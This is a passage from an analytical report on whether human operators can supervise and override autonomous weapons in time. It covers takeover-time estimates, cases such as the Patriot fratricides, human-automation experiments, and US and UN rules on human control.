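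Loitering munitions circle over an area until they find a target, but their long flights may not give operators much time to intervene. According to Scharre, Harpy can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, compared with about four and a half minutes for HARM, a missile that crews launch at a known or likely radar. Harpy's operators may be unable to recall it, in which case they can intervene only before launch. Even if they could recall it, the first sign of a mistake might be its dive towards the wrong radar, and they would see that only if the munition sent them information during the attack.

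The table applies the illustrative 7-second median to these weapons. The budgets are upper limits because they assume the operator could have seen a sign of the mistake at the start.

| Situation | Time budget at most | Operators in time |
|---|---|---|
| Harpy after launch, with no recall | None | 0% |
| Goalkeeper against a missile at twice the speed of sound | 5.5 seconds | 31% |
| Sea Sparrow in flight, shortest range | 6 seconds | 38% |
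| Phalanx before firing at a missile at twice the speed of sound | 8 seconds | 60% |
| Patriot preparing to launch | 9 seconds | 69% |
| Phalanx before firing at a friendly jet | 22 seconds | 99% |
| Sea Sparrow in flight, longest range | 25 seconds | 99% |
| Patriot crew at Al Udeid | 120 seconds | Over 99% |

### How errors accumulate

An operator who is too late to prevent the first wrong shot may still prevent others. Suppose a weapon starts to misidentify friendly aircraft and fires every 4 seconds. If the operator stops it 15 seconds after the first wrong shot, it will have fired three more times, at 4, 8 and 12 seconds. If the takeover time varies as in the earlier example, the weapon fires about 1.5 more shots on average, and in about one takeover in seven it fires at least three more.

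Real weapons can work almost this fast. Aviation Week's *Houthi Ballistic Missile Swarms Challenged Saudi Air Defenses* reports that a Saudi Patriot battery shot down six ballistic missiles in 48 seconds, or one every 8 seconds on average. At that rate, the battery would complete one more engagement during a 15-second takeover and two during a takeover of just over 16 seconds. Goalkeeper chooses its next target automatically and, according to NavWeaps, may be able to deal with two pairs of missiles only five seconds apart. Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute from a magazine of 1,550, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), so continuous fire would empty it in about 21 seconds.

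Scharre's argument about autonomous weapons centres on this accumulation. He uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a weapon could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it has, how far it can travel and how long the correction takes. He compares the stop button on a very fast machine to the steering wheel of a self-driving car in dense motorway traffic. If the person in the driving seat is not paying attention, the wheel gives only "the illusion of control".

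Suppose a fault makes an anti-radar weapon misidentify friendly radars as enemy ones. A single HARM or Harpy can destroy only one of them. A drone that needs approval for each shot might also destroy one, but the operator could then refuse to approve the next shot. A drone that needs no approval and is out of contact could fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking until it ran out of missiles. If a military had many such drones, they would probably all share the fault, whereas thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once.

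An autonomous weapon could therefore make fewer mistakes than people and still be capable of a worse disaster. Scharre also warns that low error rates can be misleading. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft it encounters would attack about 200 of them over two million encounters.

This is a good argument for limiting how much a weapon can do without approval, but it is less relevant to whether the operator will discover the first mistake. The NRC gives people credit for recovering from an error only if they have a way to correct it, a cue that reveals it, someone responsible for noticing the cue, and enough time. A wrong label that looks like every other label provides no such cue.

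The Patriot shootdowns give Scharre's argument only limited support. He credits the operators with regaining control and preventing many more fratricides, which is plausible. But a Patriot radar locked on to the American F-16 only a day after the Tornado shootdown, so the underlying problems remained. Scharre also treats both shootdowns as in-the-loop engagements, while Hawley attributes them to automatic mode. If Hawley is right, on-the-loop supervision was enough to keep the mistakes from multiplying, at least at the rate Patriot was firing.

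### Stopping a weapon and taking control of it

An operator who only wants to stop a weapon can skip much of the work of rebuilding situation awareness. If this reduced the median time needed from 7 seconds to 3, the share of operators able to intervene within 5 seconds would rise from 25 to 85 per cent.

An incident from NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo shows how long it can take to redirect a weapon. The crew of an American F-15E were steering an AGM-130, a guided weapon with a camera in its nose, towards a suspected radar in Serbia. In an account that Scharre quotes, the picture became clearer 12 seconds before impact and showed what looked like a church steeple. With 3 seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The crew took about 9 seconds even though they were already controlling the weapon and watching its target. Someone who had to take over 12 seconds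 before impact might well have been too late.

Holding fire is riskier during an attack. TWZ's *Largest Patriot Salvo in U.S. Military History* notes that the battery at Al Udeid would have been at the top of Iran's target list, and that its loss would have exposed the base to further attacks.

How sure an operator should be that an object is not a missile before holding fire depends on how many people each mistake would kill. Suppose the object is either a missile that would kill ten people if let through or a friendly jet with two people aboard. To save as many lives as possible, the operator should hold fire only if the chance that it is the jet is above 83 per cent. If it might instead be an airliner carrying 290 people, as in the Vincennes case, the threshold falls to about 3 per cent. Nobody can do this calculation properly during an attack, so commanders have to settle much of it beforehand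 in the rules of engagement.

When an engagement moves fast enough for wrong shots to accumulate, halting all fire is also dangerous. If missiles arrived as fast as the Saudi battery shot them down, a 15-second halt could let one or two through. Holding fire against a single track is less dangerous, but the operator first has to work out which track is wrong, which takes up much of the time that stopping was supposed to save.

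### Bainbridge's rule for fast failures

Bainbridge thought that the right response to a failure in a process plant depended on how quickly the failure developed. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, an operator has time to work out what is happening and shut the process down by hand. If there is less time, the operator may be able to "buy time" with responses practised so often that they need little thought. These responses require frequent training in a realistic simulator, and designers have to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every kind.

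If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, even an operator who had been following the process closely could not help. Bainbridge argues that such a process needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. Without one, "the process should not be built if the costs of failure are unacceptable".

Goalkeeper's 5.5 seconds clearly falls under this rule, so the gun's safety should not depend on a supervisor noticing a mistake. The American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, has the kind of safeguard Bainbridge had in mind. Scharre explains that it automatically sets a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft and tracks those aircraft more precisely than a person could.

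But the system has to identify an aircraft as friendly before it can protect it. The Tornado's IFF reply was missing, so a similar safeguard would have saved it only if something else had identified it as friendly. A chemical plant can shut down automatically when a sensor detects that the pressure is too high, but a weapon that has mislabelled an aircraft may have no reading that reveals the mistake, which makes a reliable automatic response harder to build.

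The second half of Bainbridge's rule is also harder to apply to defensive weapons. Deciding not to build a plant removes the risk of an explosion there, but a ship without a defensive gun can still come under missile attack. Scharre reports that at least 30 countries have defences with supervised automatic modes. For these weapons, the deaths from mistaken shots have to be weighed against the deaths the weapons prevent. The rule is more persuasive for a weapon that searches for targets, since its owner can often wait or use something else.

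### Slower engagements and pauses

Commanders can argue that they partly control how much time operators have to intervene, because they can have the weapon wait for approval or build a pause into the engagement. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, favour approval over a veto because approval keeps the operator actively involved. They make an exception when there is almost no time.

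This reply is strongest for weapons used to attack. A radar-hunting drone could send its operator a picture and keep circling while the operator studied the target. The delay might let the target escape, but it would not usually get anyone killed. Scharre similarly sees little need for fully autonomous weapons against people on foot, because attackers move too slowly for the time spent on approval to matter much.

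In air defence, the enemy largely determines how much time operators have. C-RAM waits for a person to approve each target, so approval is sometimes possible even against fast threats. One operator described the job as checking that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then pressing a button. That account does not show how well people can make those checks in the time available. Scharre cautions that an operator who trusts the system too much would be in the loop "in name only".

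Patriot's history is discouraging. The 2003 standby procedure was a deliberate pause, but it failed within two weeks. The Air Force later required authorization, which took too long for many ballistic missiles.

Pauses also help most when there is least time for them. In the illustrative example, extending the available time from 5 to 10 seconds raises the share of operators who act in time by 51 percentage points, while extending it from 20 to 25 seconds adds only about one point. Five extra seconds would therefore greatly help Goalkeeper's operator, but the missile would hit the ship before they had passed.

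A pause after the first few shots is more practical than one before the first. Stock exchanges have similar pauses, called circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. US regulators pursued them after the Dow Jones index fell nearly 10 per cent within minutes in May 2010. Scharre compares a person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker. But a commander can halt only one side's weapons, and Scharre points out that nobody can call a "time out" in war.

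Even so, a limit on consecutive shots would let fewer errors accumulate without delaying the first response. If the weapon that fired every 4 seconds had to wait for approval after every second shot, it would fire one more wrong shot during a 15-second takeover instead of three. With the same limit and one shot at each missile, the Saudi crew would have had to give approval twice in 48 seconds. A crew ready for these requests could probably manage that, but any hesitation would have come while missiles were still falling.

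## Designs and training that help operators take over

A pause gives operators more time to take over. Other remedies are meant to help them use that time better by keeping them involved before anything goes wrong, showing them what they need to know, or giving them practice. Most of the tests used simulations and people who had never operated an autonomous weapon, so applying the results to weapons is again an inference.

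### Leaving the choice to the person

In this arrangement, the computer gathers and analyses information but a person chooses what to attack, which should keep the operator weighing the evidence.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe two tests of this idea. In 1990, Crocoll and Coury had people identify and engage targets in a simulated air-defence task. An imperfect computer gave some of them facts about each target and others a recommendation about what the target was. Mistaken recommendations did more harm than mistaken facts.

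Rovira and colleagues used a more realistic battlefield simulation in 2007. Participants had to find the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid listed the possible pairings with facts such as the distance between the units. Of the other three, one ranked all the pairings, one offered the best three and one named the best. These three improved accuracy more than the list did when the aids were right, but when the aids were wrong, accuracy dropped sharply with all three and not with the list. The drop was larger with aids that were right 80 per cent of the time than with aids that were right 60 per cent of the time, presumably because people had less reason to doubt the more reliable aids.

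A crew without recommendations will be slower, because reliable recommendations shortened the time people took to choose a target. Against a salvo of ballistic missiles, the crew may be too slow. Leaving the choice to a person also gives little protection if the information they see is wrong. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, a plain list of tracks would still have falsely shown the crew a missile.

### Switching tasks according to workload

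Adaptive automation changes the machine's share of the work during operation. It takes tasks from an overloaded operator and gives some back when the operator has too little to do.

Parasuraman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised an uncrewed aircraft and a ground vehicle, answered messages and watched a map for changes. In one condition, participants identified all the targets themselves. In another, the computer took over this task at a set point. In the third, it took over only if the participant had been missing more than half of the changes on the map. After the set point, people noticed the most map changes in the third condition and the fewest when they identified all the targets themselves. Their answers to questions about enemy threats followed the same pattern, and both kinds of automation reduced workload.

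*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined studies from industrial settings and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US nuclear regulator, is also favourable, but it found only limited research on whether people cope better when the automation fails, which is what matters in a takeover.

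If the computer decides when to hand tasks over or take them back, operators may lose track of which tasks are theirs, but leaving the decision to operators gives them one more thing to think about when they are busy. In one study that O'Hara and Higgins review, people performed better and felt more confident when they chose when to switch than when the computer switched in response to their performance, but their workload was higher. Switching itself can also be disruptive. Students playing Tetris lost their train of thought when the computer's help started or stopped, although the switches came on a fixed schedule and may have been badly timed.

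Adaptive automation may also be too slow for weapons. Parasuraman and colleagues warn that a computer can take from tens of seconds to many minutes to detect that someone's performance has slipped, and a Patriot engagement may be over in two minutes. A system that responds to workload would also take the most work away from the crew during the heaviest attacks, when the weapon fires fastest and a repeated mistake would do the most damage. None of these experiments tested this second problem.

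### The Army's experiment with 24 aviators

In 2025 the US Army tested two features of adaptive automation together: how control is transferred and how much information the display shows. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,600 flying hours.

The aviators did four tasks at once on a desktop computer. They pressed a button when a light came on, changed radio settings when they heard their call sign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and pumped fuel between tanks. The computer could take over any of these tasks, and the researchers set it to perform about as well as a decent beginner. It used a model of the current tasks' combined demands to determine when to switch.

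Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions, one for each combination of handoff and display:

- In a voluntary handoff, a switch changed colour to suggest giving up a task or taking one back, and the aviator decided whether to do so.
- In a forced handoff, the computer made the change itself and the aviator could not reverse it.
- The transparent display had an extra panel with the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. It also gave the aviator some say in how the system made its decisions.
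- The opaque display left out this panel and showed only the switches.

The simulation froze during each session for questions about the three levels of situation awareness. The average scores, where 1 is perfect, were:

| Display and handoff | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, forced | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Opaque, voluntary | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Transparent, forced | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
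| Transparent, voluntary | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Voluntary handoffs preserved comprehension, with an average score of about 0.84 compared with 0.64 for forced ones. Vogl and colleagues report an effect of the handoff method on awareness of η² = .58, based on ten measures combined, including eye movements and self-ratings. This means that the handoff method accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in scores that remained after excluding the effects of the display and steady differences between aviators. For comprehension alone, the figure was .63.

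One of the comprehension questions asked which tasks the computer had recently been doing. People who pressed a switch to hand over a task will naturally remember this better than people whose tasks were handed over automatically, so the result may mainly show better mode awareness. That would still be valuable in a weapon, since lost mode awareness contributed to the F/A-18 shootdown. Perception was somewhat worse with voluntary handoffs, perhaps because considering each suggestion distracted people from the tasks.

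Aviators who voluntarily handed over the fuel task also spent less time looking at it. Vogl and colleagues regard this as a sign of well-judged trust. With a weapon, the same behavior could equally be complacency, and the experiment can't distinguish the two.

The researchers expected the transparent display to reduce workload and improve awareness. They report that it instead raised workload (η² = .35) and lowered both comprehension and projection. The drop in comprehension occurred mostly with forced handoffs. With voluntary ones, comprehension fell only from 0.85 to 0.82.

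The other two claims are hard to reconcile with the researchers' averages. Projection scores were more than twice as high with the transparent display, not lower. The claim about workload rests mainly on how well the aviators managed the tasks together and responded to the lights, and the averages for both are better with the transparent display. The aviators' ratings of their workload hardly differed. Either the averages or the written conclusions must be wrong, so the experiment only weakly supports the researchers' advice to make opaque displays the default. Their other main recommendation, to use voluntary handoffs except in emergencies, has better support.

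A battery of tasks like this is good for studying how people divide their attention. Every aviator faced the same controlled demands under all four conditions, so differences in skill between them matter less. But the aviators had no targets to identify, no enemy trying to deceive them and nobody's life at stake. They were busy throughout each session, whereas an air-defence crew may wait for hours. The automation was also deliberately mediocre, so they had good reason to monitor it. Most importantly, the handoffs were responses to workload, so the experiment did not test whether anyone would notice a weapon about to fire at the wrong aircraft, or stop it in time.

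### When transparency helps

Other research is more favourable to transparent displays. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them on military tasks. Transparency tended to help people who judged a computer's proposals, or who supervised it and stepped in when necessary, and it rarely added to their workload. Its effect on people who only watched was unclear. None of the nine experiments that measured situation awareness found that transparency reduced it.

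That review counts results for and against without calculating an average effect. Rajabiyazdi calculated one from ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average. Some newer experiments have had clearer results. Greater transparency made decisions faster and more accurate and reduced workload in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* and in *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025).

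Part of the conflict probably comes from what the displays show. In the NASA talk on the lumberjack effect, Wickens describes research with 48 people who had experience of air traffic control. A computer recommended ways to keep aircraft apart. After a long run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have brought one aircraft too close to another. Half of the participants had an extra side-view display that showed the aircraft's heights. They coped much better with this first failure than the others and knew more about the traffic.

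The side view let people check the advice against evidence about the aircraft. The Army's panel showed how the computer estimated workload, which does not help people hear a call sign or notice a light. The Vincennes crew needed something like the side view because their screens did not show whether the airliner was climbing or descending.

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) found that transparency in automated advice made people faster and reduced their workload. Gegoff and colleagues think this was because they used icons and graphics, whereas earlier experiments had often used text that people had to stop and read.

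A separate panel may also compete for attention, and the Army's was added to an already busy screen. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which licensed nuclear operators responded faster when information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled. When a computer ran the whole plant and had its own displays, the operators noticed fewer problems. The automation differed as well as the displays, so the separate displays may not have caused this.

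The important test for a takeover is whether people reject wrong advice. In some experiments in the review, transparency helped them do so. Gegoff and colleagues found that it made people better at accepting correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, people followed an aid in 71 per cent of the cases where it was wrong. Explanations made them trust the aid more but did not make them less likely to follow its mistakes.

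An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. An accurate explanation of the Tornado's label would have pointed to its missile-like flight path, which would probably have reassured the Patriot crew that the computer was right. Puscas also cautions that dashboards meant to explain artificial intelligence add complications that can weaken human control.

### Early warnings

Drivers generally cope better with 8 seconds' notice than with 4, and a weapon could similarly alert its operator before a decision is due. It might sound a tone a minute before an aircraft reaches the firing line, which would be easy as long as the computer is tracking the aircraft properly. Warning the operator that the computer might be wrong is much harder, because the computer has to detect when its own assessment may be unreliable.

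Some systems display how confident the computer is in each recommendation, but the results so far are disappointing. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also tested confidence information and found that it did not make people more accurate. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had people avoid collisions in a simple ship simulation and found no benefit from showing confidence estimates beside the advice. People did better when the instructions beforehand explained which facts the aid used. Such an explanation takes no time during an engagement, so it may suit weapons better than a live estimate.

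Warnings also have drawbacks. Operators will learn to ignore warnings that are frequent and usually unnecessary. If warnings are rare, operators may take the absence of one to mean that all is well, although a computer can assign high confidence to a wrong judgment.

### Practice by hand

Short spells of manual work can keep people who monitor automation alert, as well as maintain their skills. In an experiment that Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published in 1996, people monitored automated engine gauges while doing other tasks, and missed many of the automation's failures. Some then watched the gauges without the automation for ten minutes. When it came back on, they caught more of its failures than people who had used it throughout.

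Varied practice may also help people understand the machine. O'Hara and Higgins describe a 2003 study by Ryser in which trainees ran a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised with several levels of automation understood the automation's role better than those who trained mainly by hand or mainly with high automation. In another study they review, people using an aid that recommended targets made more accurate decisions if they had just used one that only supplied information.

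An air-defence crew could practise in a similar way by classifying aircraft before seeing the computer's labels. This would be slower and less accurate than using the labels, so crews would have to do it on recorded tracks or in quiet periods when the weapon could not fire. It would not help with ballistic missiles that nobody can intercept by hand. How long the benefit lasts is also unclear, because the 1996 experiment tested people only minutes later.

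### Simulators and unannounced failures

A simulator lets crews experience failures that would be deadly in real life. The timing and type of failure should be a surprise, or people may learn only to carry out a procedure when an instructor tells them to. The co-pilots of Air France 447 had practised stalls, but in training they had known the warning was coming.

*Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman and colleagues, 2018) tested whether unpredictable training helps pilots handle surprises. Two groups of ten pilots practised handling a partly disabled aircraft in a simulator, one with varied, unpredictable exercises and the other with predictable ones. When both groups later faced an unexpected problem, the group with unpredictable training applied what they had learned better. In the space-capsule experiments, people who had seen the automated aid fail during training were also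 more likely to check its diagnoses. Both results support including surprise failures in training, but the participants did not have to wait long for the real failure.

Hawley doubts that simulators can prepare people for extreme events. One reason, which Bainbridge gave in 1983, is that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. She concluded that training should teach operators general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. An exercise before the F/A-18 shootdown could have included a false missile track, but hardly anyone would have thought to combine it with the new standby procedure.

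This is a reason not to rely on simulators alone, but crews can still use them to learn that a label may be wrong even when the system reports high confidence, and to practise asking for outside evidence. The Army would have to give crews more training time and keep them in post long enough to benefit. Weapons that continue to learn after delivery would make training harder. Puscas notes that their operators would need additional courses, since they could otherwise be relying on what they learned about an earlier version.

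### A safe default

Designers can make the weapon safe if the operator does nothing, instead of helping the operator act faster. A self-driving car that stops when nobody takes the wheel works this way. A weapon could break off its attack if it loses contact with its operator or if the operator has not confirmed the target by a set time.

Aborting by default suits weapons that search for targets, because aborting usually means only a missed opportunity. An enemy could jam the radio link to make the weapon abort, but this would not make it attack the wrong target. In air defence, people can die if the system holds fire against a real missile. For such cases, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend the opposite default, which lets the system take certain protective actions without the crew's permission.

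The default can differ between targets. C-RAM's no-fire zones, for example, protect friendly aircraft without blocking fire at other targets. Operators also need to know the default, and the pilots of the Nogales drone did not.

Engineers can test much of a weapon's safe default without an operator, by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon aborts. They would still need operators to find out whether people become less careful when they know about the default.

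### Deciding before the engagement

Commanders can also make some of the difficult decisions in advance. Puscas describes proposals to limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can attack and the area and period in which it can operate. These limits leave the operator with fewer possible mistakes to look for.

The number of weapons per operator is also a design decision. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) describes a simulation by Cummings and Guerlain in which people redirected missiles in flight while answering messages. Their performance declined when they managed more than 16 missiles. An operator who also had to check each target for mistakes could probably manage far fewer.

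In 2018, Larry Lewis of the research organization CNA proposed a broader approach than keeping a person in charge of the final decision to fire, which diplomats discussing autonomous weapons had concentrated on. He argued that this would not protect civilians well enough, because people often make that decision badly. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by US forces in Afghanistan. In one case, soldiers mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men.

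Lewis wants people to control the whole targeting process, so that fewer decisions are made under pressure. From 2009, the international force in Afghanistan gave more attention to the risk to civilians when planning operations. For example, it watched areas beforehand to learn what normal life there looked like. Lewis reports that such measures reduced civilian casualties with no apparent harm to the missions.

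This evidence comes from real operations, a considerable advantage over a desktop simulation. But the war was changing in other ways at the same time, and people made the decisions, not autonomous weapons. Planning also takes time and military intelligence that a crew under sudden attack may not have, and a decision made in advance can be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

Lewis suggests introducing autonomy first where civilians are rare or easy to identify, and gives air defence as one example. The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655, which killed 290 people, is a strong reason to doubt that example. Still, narrowing the criteria Patriot used to identify missiles earlier might have saved the Tornado.

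### Which remedies weapon operators have tried

Hardly any of these tests involved professional weapons operators, and no published experiment appears to have tested any of the remedies on the trained crew of an autonomous weapon. The closest is probably Hancock's experiment, in which 12 pilots either fired simulated weapons themselves or let the computer do it. The Army's aviators were also military professionals, but their tasks involved lights, radios and fuel tanks. In *Task Handoff Between Humans and Automation* (Brown, Folger and colleagues, 2021), 20 American officers fought a forest fire in a computer game. They handed over more tasks when the automation could do more, but felt no less busy.

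Armed forces have tried two of the remedies in the field. Troops in Afghanistan worked under the new planning rules, though with ordinary weapons. After 2003, the Army taught Patriot crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes kept occurring in tests. Neither change had a comparison group, so nobody knows how many wrong shots it prevented.

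## What the evidence means for rules that require human control

Governments that want people to control autonomous weapons must write rules without knowing how often an operator can successfully take over from one. Most existing and draft rules require a way for someone to stop the weapon. They are less precise about what the operator should understand, and they don't specify how many seconds the operator needs.

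### American rules

The Department of Defense's directive requires people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). An officer could arguably satisfy it by thinking carefully before switching a weapon on, even with no power to stop it afterwards. The directive's definition of an operator-supervised weapon is more demanding. The operator must be able to end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which covers the power to intervene and, loosely, the time to do so.

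The directive also requires systems to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", as quoted in *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph (Deveraux, 2026). This requirement is useful, but a system can be explainable without its operator understanding it in time. Investigators could explain afterwards why Patriot had labelled the Tornado a missile, but the crew had about a minute to decide and no evidence against the label.

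The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed in September 2026. The government had not published a new version by late that month, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved more specific requirements in its draft of the annual defence bill, which the full Congress could still change. Weapons would have to allow supervision, give operators a way to intervene or end an attack, include fail-safe manual control, supply adequate monitoring data and keep records of how they selected targets.

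The monitoring data could help a lot if "adequate" means that it makes mistakes easy to see, which the Vincennes crew's screens did not do. Manual control would help less because it is the most demanding kind of takeover.

### The UN negotiations

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems drafts possible rules. Its *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025 calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

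Under the draft, states should train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do, give them interfaces they can understand, and test weapons in realistic simulations. States should also reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer too readily.

The draft makes the power to intervene optional. States should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon "in a timely manner and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralize itself. Because of the "and/or", a weapon that nobody can recall would comply if it switched itself off after an hour, even though it might have attacked the wrong target by then. The draft also does not define "timely".

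Another provision would do more to help an operator who is slow to notice a mistake. Under it, states should control a weapon's effects, for example by limiting what types of target it can attack, where it can operate, how long it can run and how many attacks it can make by itself. A weapon limited to two attacks can hit at most two wrong targets before a person has to look at the situation again.

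In September 2026, at the end of the experts' final session, American and Russian diplomats forced the removal from the text of a requirement for people to review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). This requirement had been the closest thing in the text to in-the-loop control. The diplomats also deleted wording that required systems to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way, according to Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026). Both articles summarize a Washington Post investigation that relied partly on anonymous sources.

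On the last day, Türkiye said for the record that it did not see the references to human control as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control of a weapon. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the group's definition of an autonomous weapon depended on what a system could do. Under that definition, Patriot might count as autonomous even while its crew approved every shot, because the crew could switch it to automatic mode. Governments can therefore agree on the words "human control" while disagreeing about what an operator must be able to do.

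The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, although campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to it. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide later whether it should be binding. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a critical account of the talks, Løvold (2026) writes that Russia rejected the word "negotiate" and objected to the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which was removed from the text in the early hours of the last day. The outcome places no new duty on weapon operators for now.

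### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the September deletions, argues for keeping the draft's measures on human control and its requirement that weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects may no longer be in military use when the weapon finds them. For example, a bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be carrying civilians by then.

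These proposals mainly concern what people know before they activate a weapon. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes a joint call by the UN and the ICRC to prohibit weapons whose operator cannot predict the outcome of using force. An operator can take hours to predict the outcome before an attack but may have only seconds to catch a mistake during it.

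Restricting targets works only if the weapon recognizes them correctly. A rule that allows attacks on missiles does not protect an airliner that the computer has labelled a missile. The laws of war mainly protect civilians and people who can no longer fight, so a treaty based on them might do little to prevent fratricides like those of 2003.

### Is an imperfect override worth having?

A human override can save lives even if it stops only half of a weapon's attacks on friendly aircraft. The operator may have information that the computer lacks, such as a call from an airbase, and even a late stop can prevent another mistaken shot.

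The benefit of an override depends on how often operators also stop the weapon when it is right. Suppose the weapon targets 990 missiles, each of which would kill ten people, and ten friendly jets with two people aboard each. An operator who saves five of the jets saves ten lives, but mistakenly letting one missile through cancels that gain. If the ten aircraft were airliners carrying 290 people each, the operator would have to let 145 missiles through to cancel the gain. An unreliable override is therefore easier to justify where there are airliners than where nearly everything in the sky is a missile.

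An override can also make other people less careful. A commander who assumes that the operator will catch any mistake may switch the weapon on in crowded airspace. This is the best reason to call an override nominal until someone has shown that operators can use it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* states, "Human oversight cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator."

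An April 2026 paper on AI in warfare by ARI, an American advocacy group, argues that on-the-loop oversight "collapses under realistic operational conditions" because too much trust in the machine and too little time lead operators to approve whatever it does. The experiments support a milder claim. In Victor's test-track study, more than a quarter of the drivers hit the obstacle, which is a poor record but not a collapse. However, the drivers had an unmistakable object in front of them, and a weapon operator may not.

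ARI expects machine learning to make supervision harder. Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules that engineers can trace, while a system trained on examples may give a confident wrong answer, without warning, when conditions differ from its training. This difference may matter less to operators than to engineers, since Patriot also gave its operators no warning when its fixed rules misclassified the Tornado.

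### A five-second minimum

ARI proposes that Congress guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that have to react faster. ARI also wants the military to certify AI systems before buying them, with a standard document that lists each system's known failures and suitable uses.

An inspector could measure whether a weapon gives its operator a legal minimum amount of time, which is not possible with a requirement for "appropriate" judgement. The rule would also stop designers from cutting the operator's time below the minimum to make a weapon faster.

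But five seconds is very little time for an operator who has not been following the situation. In the earlier illustrative example, most operators could stop the weapon in that time, but only about a quarter could work out what was happening and act on it. Operators could have time to refuse a shot that already looked suspicious, but they would rarely have time to discover that a plausible label was wrong.

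The effect of the five-second minimum also depends on whether the weapon then waits for approval or fires if no one has objected. ARI intends the minimum to make semi-autonomous operation the default, which suggests that the weapon would wait for approval, but a law would have to make that explicit.

The exemption for fast defences is sensible, because waiting five seconds could use up nearly all the time Goalkeeper has to stop a supersonic missile. But the exemption also covers many of the existing weapons that are hardest to supervise. The rule would matter most for weapons that search for targets, and with those the military could usually wait much longer than five seconds.

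### Weapons too fast to supervise

Many people who want strict rules for other weapons accept that missile defences should run with little human involvement. Deveraux calls this kind of protection a generally accepted necessity and classes it as teamwork between people and machines rather than as the use of autonomous weapons. The best argument for this exception is that a person too slow to correct the machine adds nothing, and waiting for that person may get everyone on the ship killed. Crews can still decide when to switch the defence on and keep friendly aircraft away from it.

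Patriot's history shows how an exception for automatic mode can spread. Crews adopted the mode against Scud missiles in 1991, and by 2003 batteries were using it in airspace full of coalition aircraft. A rule could limit the exception to periods when an attack is under way or expected and commanders have kept friendly aircraft out of range. That would make the defence less convenient, and a surprise attack might come when automatic mode was off.

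Others conclude that nobody should use a weapon that nobody can supervise. As with Bainbridge's rule for industrial processes, this argument is stronger for weapons that search for targets than for defences that people need to survive an attack.

A ban on weapons that nobody can supervise would cover different weapons from the ICRC's ban on unpredictable ones. A ship's gun may be too fast to supervise but fairly predictable if the crew activates it only on the open sea when missiles are approaching. A drone that searches a city for hours may give its operator plenty of time to intervene, but nobody can predict at launch what it will find. The ICRC's standard seems better suited to the gun, since supervision could not make it safe. The drone's operator would need both a good prediction and a working link to the drone.

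### Judging operators by their missions

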